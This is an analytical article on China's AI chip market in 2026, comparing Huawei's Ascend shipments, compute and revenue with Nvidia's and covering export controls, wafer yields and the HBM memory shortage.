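At the September 2026 round table, a reporter asked Xu what share of the Chinese market Huawei has. According to Huawei's English summary, he said it was hard to collect data on Nvidia's share, but that "based on the data we have collected, Ascend has surpassed NVIDIA". In the Chinese version from 母, he says Ascend has probably done so. Xu gave no percentage in either version, and didn't say whether he was counting chips or money, or over what period.

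Four weeks later, figures from the market-research firm IDC showed Nvidia ahead of Huawei in China. Nvidia shipped 678,000 AI accelerators there in the first half of 2026, or 34% of the total, and Huawei shipped 572,000, or 28%, according to TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026), which summarises a Reuters report. A year earlier, Nvidia had shipped about 1.2 million and Huawei a little over 300,000.

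Xu's claim may have come true since June. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026. If IDC is right about the first half, that leaves more than 900,000 for the second half, well above Nvidia's 678,000 in the first half. However, some of Huawei's chips will go into its own cloud or reach customers only in 2027.

### Chips, compute and money

IDC did not say which Nvidia chips make up the company's 34% share of China's data-centre AI chip market, or whether they include the banned Blackwell chips, the B200 and B300, according to 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026). secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026) reports that Nvidia assumes no revenue from data-centre compute in China in the quarter to January 2027. A fall from 678,000 chips in six months to none would be abrupt, so IDC may be counting some chips that Nvidia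 first sold to buyers in other countries.

Whether Huawei or Nvidia leads in computing power depends on the type of Nvidia chip. Based on Epoch AI's mix of Ascend chips for 2026, the average Ascend equals about 0.6 of an H100, so Huawei's 572,000 chips would equal roughly 340,000 H100s. The H20, which Nvidia designed to comply with US limits, does about 15% as much 8-bit arithmetic as an H100, while the H200 does as much as an H100. If all of Nvidia's 678,000 chips were H20s, they would equal about 100,000 H100s and Huawei would lead by more than three to one, but Nvidia would lead by two to one if they were all H200s.

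Nvidia probably still led by revenue in that half-year. Huawei expects $12 billion of AI chip revenue in 2026, based on existing orders, according to a Financial Times report cited in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China’s AI chip crown in 2026* (2026). That is $8,000 per chip if spread over 1.5 million chips. At that price, Huawei's first-half shipments were worth about $4.6 billion. Nvidia could have matched that total by charging less than $7,000 per chip, and buyers reportedly paid $10,000 to $12,000 for its H20.

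Chips shipped in one half-year are also only a small part of what Chinese companies use. These companies still have Nvidia hardware from the years when Nvidia had almost the whole market, and some rent Nvidia hardware abroad. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) records the committee's chairman citing reports that Chinese developers remotely use advanced American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. Counts of shipments to China exclude those chips, although the same customers use them for the same work.

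Forecasts and headlines vary even more than the counts. Bernstein expects Huawei to take half the market in 2026, and the Financial Times expects it to have the largest share. Wccftech's *Huawei Is The Biggest Winner In China's AI Market After NVIDIA Pullout* (2026) gives Huawei a 60% share of the market in its headline, but the Financial Times passage it quotes says sales will rise by at least 60%, so the headline is probably a misreading.

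Li (2026), in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*, reported in July that Chinese chips had passed half of the country's market. That fits IDC's count, in which companies other than Nvidia have 66%. Analysts expect Chinese accelerators to reach 90%, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*. IDC also found that accelerators other than GPUs outsold GPUs for the first time, with 1.016 million non-GPU units sold, according to Radar Digital's *Nvidia falls to 34% in China and Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). Huawei's NPUs make up more than half of those non-GPU units.

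### Export controls and Chinese pressure

Both governments have made it harder for Nvidia to sell in China, at first the American one and later the Chinese one as well.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | The US bars Nvidia's A100 and H100 from China. Nvidia designs the A800 and H800 to stay within the rules. |
| October 2023 | The US bars those too. Nvidia designs the H20. |
| December 2024 | The US restricts sales of HBM to China, which hurts Chinese chip companies. |
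| April 2025 | The US requires a licence for the H20, and sales stop. |
| Summer 2025 | The US agrees to license the H20 in return for 15% of the revenue. Chinese regulators summon Nvidia over the chip's security. |
| September 2025 | China's internet regulator reportedly tells large companies to stop buying the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia chip for the Chinese market. |
| December 2025 | President Trump agrees to let Nvidia sell the more powerful H200 in China. |
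| First half of 2026 | H200 sales stall as Beijing favours Chinese chips. |
| November 2026 | Nvidia leaves Chinese data-centre compute out of its forecast for the next quarter. |

The Associated Press's *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China* (2026) reports that Beijing had switched to encouraging Chinese chips by the time Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, won permission to sell the H200. China Money Network's *Huawei Gains Ground in China’s AI Chip Market, Nvidia’s Share Falls* (2026) reports that companies in China also need approval to import the Nvidia chips that US rules allow, and Tom's Hardware reports that those approvals have been slow.

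Policy explains most of Nvidia's fall. Huang told the Associated Press that Nvidia had about 95% of the Chinese market before the export controls. Between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, Nvidia's shipments fell by about 530,000 chips, roughly twice Huawei's gain. If Nvidia had shipped as many chips as it did a year earlier, it would have outsold Huawei by two to one.

Huawei's own growth owes less to the controls in the short run, because it sells every chip it can get and could not have sold more even if Nvidia had shipped none. Policy guaranteed Huawei a market, which makes it safer for the company and its suppliers to build factories. But the controls also cut Huawei off from TSMC and from foreign HBM. If neither government had interfered, Huawei would have much better chips but would face a much stronger competitor in China. I expect Nvidia would lead comfortably, though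 the 95% is weak evidence for this, since Huawei lost TSMC only a year after launching its first large Ascend.

When Xu presented his roadmap in September 2025, TelecomTV observed in *As China sidelines Nvidia, Huawei and Alibaba step up* that China's technology giants and telecoms operators would still like access to Nvidia's products. Tom's Hardware takes continued smuggling as a sign of the same demand, especially for training, but sees real competition from Chinese chips in inference. Xu himself told the round table that Ascend still lags behind its competitors, and that customers choose it because of geopolitics and because they want several suppliers. He added that Chinese chips may be less advanced but that buyers need not worry about losing access to them. Customers still have to wait for Ascend, however.

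On December 3, 2026, Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reports that he had never acknowledged the smuggling before. In *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he maintains that Nvidia has not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them to China. He adds that Nvidia has developed software to help detect smuggling, but that no company can stop it alone.

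The testimony supports Xu's caveat that Nvidia's share is hard to measure. It also fits the traces of Blackwell hardware that Unemployment Labs found in recent Chinese models, though models trained on chips rented abroad could show the same traces.

### How many chips a wafer yields

Huawei's output depends first on SMIC, which makes most of its processors. A factory prints many dies on a round wafer of silicon 300 millimetres across and then cuts them apart. Defects land on the wafer more or less at random, so the share of dies without one is roughly

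e^(−die area × defects per unit of area).

SMIC doesn't publish its defect rate, so the table assumes about 0.26 defects per square centimetre for the 910C and the 950, which have two dies per chip. That rate comes from Epoch AI's example of phone dies of 137 square millimetres, 70% of which are good.

| | 910C | 950 |
|---|---|---|
| Area of one die | 665 mm² | 400 mm² |
| Whole dies that fit on a wafer | About 80 | About 143 |
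| Share without a defect | 18% | 35% |
| Good dies per wafer | 14 | 50 |
| Chips per wafer | 7 | 25 |
| Compute per wafer, in H100s | 6 | 13 |

On these assumptions, the 950's smaller dies give Huawei more than three times as many chips and twice as much compute per wafer, even though each chip is slower. Real yields are probably higher for both chips, because a manufacturer can switch off a faulty core and sell the rest of the die. The many versions of the 950 with different numbers of cores suggest that Huawei does this.

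The calculation also suggests that wafer supply does not limit Huawei in 2026. Epoch AI expects it to make about 1.07 million 950s. At 25 per wafer, with a fifth lost in packaging, these would need around 4,500 wafers a month. SemiAnalysis put SMIC's capacity for advanced chips at 60,000 wafers a month in 2026, rising to 80,000 in 2027, and called the estimate conservative. Phone processors and other companies' chips need part of that capacity, but even if yields were half as good, the 950 would use only 15% of the 2026 capacity.

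SemiAnalysis likewise concluded that China could make more than enough processor dies, and noted that Huawei is building its own factories. Supply could tighten later because the 970 needs far more silicon per chip than the 950.

### The memory shortage

HBM is harder to get. China's leading memory manufacturer, CXMT, is only beginning to make it in volume, and a second company, XMC, makes much less. Epoch AI therefore estimates Huawei's output by adding up how many chips each source of memory can support.

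| Chip | Source of memory | Estimated units in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Slower memory that Chinese companies can make | 750,000 |
| 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled by the end of 2025 | 430,000 |
| 950DT | HBM from CXMT and XMC | 240,000 |
| 950DT | Foreign HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 |

The total matches the 1.5 million units that the Wall Street Journal says Huawei expects to ship. The match provides limited confirmation, because half the total comes from a press report of Huawei's plans for the 950PR.

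The stockpile dates from late 2024, when Chinese companies bought about 13 million stacks of HBM before the American restrictions took effect. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei got 80% of them, or 10.4 million. It estimates that Huawei used about 7.6 million on the chips it made through 2025, including stacks lost in packaging. The remaining 2.8 million are enough for 280,000 of Huawei's 910C chips, at eight stacks per chip and with the same losses. Huawei also used smuggled HBM in 2025, which left enough of the stockpile for another 150,000 chips.

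This part of the estimate depends heavily on the assumption that Huawei got 80% of the stacks. At 60%, it would have had 7.8 million, and what remained would be enough for about 20,000 chips instead of 280,000. The smuggling figures are even less reliable. Epoch AI derives them from unusually high revenue at two distributors and an assumed price of $15 per gigabyte, and calls the result speculative.

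If the estimates are about right, a third of the Ascend chips Huawei makes in 2026, and over two-fifths of their computing power, depend on foreign memory. Some of the processors are also foreign. Epoch AI reports that Huawei obtained about $500 million worth of TSMC wafers through an intermediary in 2024, and expects it to use up its stockpiles of both the memory and the wafers in 2026. Huawei's rise in IDC's count therefore depends partly on supplies that it cannot easily replace.

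CXMT would have to fill the gap. SemiAnalysis expects it to devote 30,000 wafers a month to HBM by the end of 2026, up from 5,000 a year earlier, and 100,000 in 2028. It takes about five months to get from starting a memory wafer to finishing an Ascend chip, so most of the increase in 2026 will go into chips finished in 2027. Epoch AI calculates that by 2028 Chinese HBM alone could support chips equal to about one million H100s a year. Huawei's 2026 output, using memory from all sources, equals 880,000 H100s.

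Nvidia's output in 2026 is equivalent to about 23 million H100s, or 26 times Huawei's. Epoch AI thinks Huawei would reach only 11% of Nvidia's output in 2028 even if it smuggled in ten times as much HBM that year as Chinese manufacturers could supply, at a cost of more than $40 billion.

### Xu's forecast for 2029

Xu told the round table that the shortage should last until around 2029, when he expects global supply and demand to balance, and that China might take a little longer. According to 母's summary, he said that the industry worldwide had not prepared for such a surge in demand, and that severe shortages let makers of memory and optical modules charge high prices whatever the quality of their products. Huawei can fully meet its customers' demand only when supply and demand balance across the whole Chinese industry.

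He didn't explain how he arrived at 2029, and he allowed for changes in technology. The date is broadly consistent with Epoch AI's model, in which Chinese HBM production grows quickly until 2030. Nvidia's commitments to buy supplies also point to a long shortage. They rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in a single quarter, according to secwatch.observer, and companies rarely commit such sums when parts are easy to find.

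Optical parts matter more to Huawei than to Nvidia, which uses copper inside its racks. At 14 transceivers per chip, a thousand full 910C supernodes would need more than five million of them. Huawei has some protection because, as Xu pointed out, it makes optical components and modules itself.

### Sales abroad

While the shortage lasts, Huawei will export very little. Xu said that Chinese customers with urgent needs come first, and that Huawei serves a small number of customers abroad who cannot buy elsewhere or who insist on a second option. Huawei is therefore not selling to most of the customers for whom it would have to compete directly with Nvidia.

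According to The Straits Times, Huawei is exploring Malaysia and Egypt as markets. A reporter at the round table mentioned reports that Malaysia was considering the 910C for a national AI system, and Xu neither confirmed nor denied them. Earlier, in May 2025, a Malaysian deputy minister announced a project with 3,000 Ascend chips, but her office soon withdrew the statement. Even if the project had gone ahead, its chips would equal 0.2% of Huawei's 2026 production.

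American pressure helps explain the hesitation. The Commerce Department issued its warning about using Ascend chips that same month, so a government or company that also wants Nvidia's chips, or does business in the United States, takes a risk by buying Huawei's. Buyers that Washington has already cut off risk less, and they are among the few Xu says Huawei will serve.

Huawei can also sell computing power abroad without exporting hardware, as with the Shantou cluster and Huawei Cloud's Ascend 950 service. But the chips used for this come from the same limited supply, and customers must be willing to send their data to Huawei.

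### Huawei's Chinese rivals

Huawei is far ahead of every other Chinese supplier. The table gives IDC's market share figures for the first half of 2026. Unit numbers for the smaller companies are calculated from a total of about two million.

| Supplier | Share of units | Units |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei | 28% | 572,000 |
| T-Head (Alibaba) | 7% | About 140,000 |
| Cambricon | 5% | About 100,000 |
| Kunlunxin (Baidu) | 4% | About 80,000 |
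| Hygon | 3% | About 60,000 |

Deng (2026), in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market*, names Huawei and Cambricon as the companies likely to gain most from Nvidia's retreat, but T-Head shipped more chips than Cambricon. T-Head has an advantage over Cambricon because its parent runs China's largest cloud business and can use the chips itself. Baidu can likewise use Kunlunxin's chips. Making chips also helps these companies avoid depending on Huawei, which competes with them in cloud services and models.

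Some of Huawei's rivals are easier for Nvidia customers to switch to. Kunlunxin is developing chips compatible with CUDA, according to Caixin Global (2025), so a customer could keep more of its code than with an Ascend. Beijing's preference for Chinese chips also helps all Chinese suppliers equally, and nine of the eleven that IDC tracks increased their shipments.

The growth of Alibaba, Baidu, Cambricon and Biren affects Huawei's supply as well as its sales, because they need the same memory. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei's share of CXMT's HBM will fall from 75% in 2026 to 65% in 2028 as these companies expand.

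### Huawei's AI revenue beside Nvidia's

Huawei's AI chip revenue would grow from $7.5 billion in 2025 to $12 billion in 2026, according to the Financial Times' figures. Export controls are forcing Nvidia to give up the Chinese market, which its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has valued at $50 billion, according to 凤凰网. Huawei's 2026 revenue would be less than a quarter of that amount.

Nvidia is growing faster than Huawei from a much larger base. It reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion in its latest quarter, up 110% from a year earlier, while Huawei expects 60% growth for the year. At that quarterly rate, Nvidia would take in $430 billion over a full year, about 36 times the $12 billion that Huawei expects. On the same rough comparison, the ratio was about 26 in 2025.

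Huawei's lower chip prices account for much of the difference. Its chips sell for an average of $8,000, a fifth of the roughly $40,000 that Epoch AI gives for Nvidia's B300. The average should rise as Huawei sells more of the 950DT, which Epoch AI assumes costs $20,000. At $8,000 each, Huawei would have to sell more than 13 million chips to match Nvidia's latest quarter, about nine times as many as it is likely to make in all of 2026.
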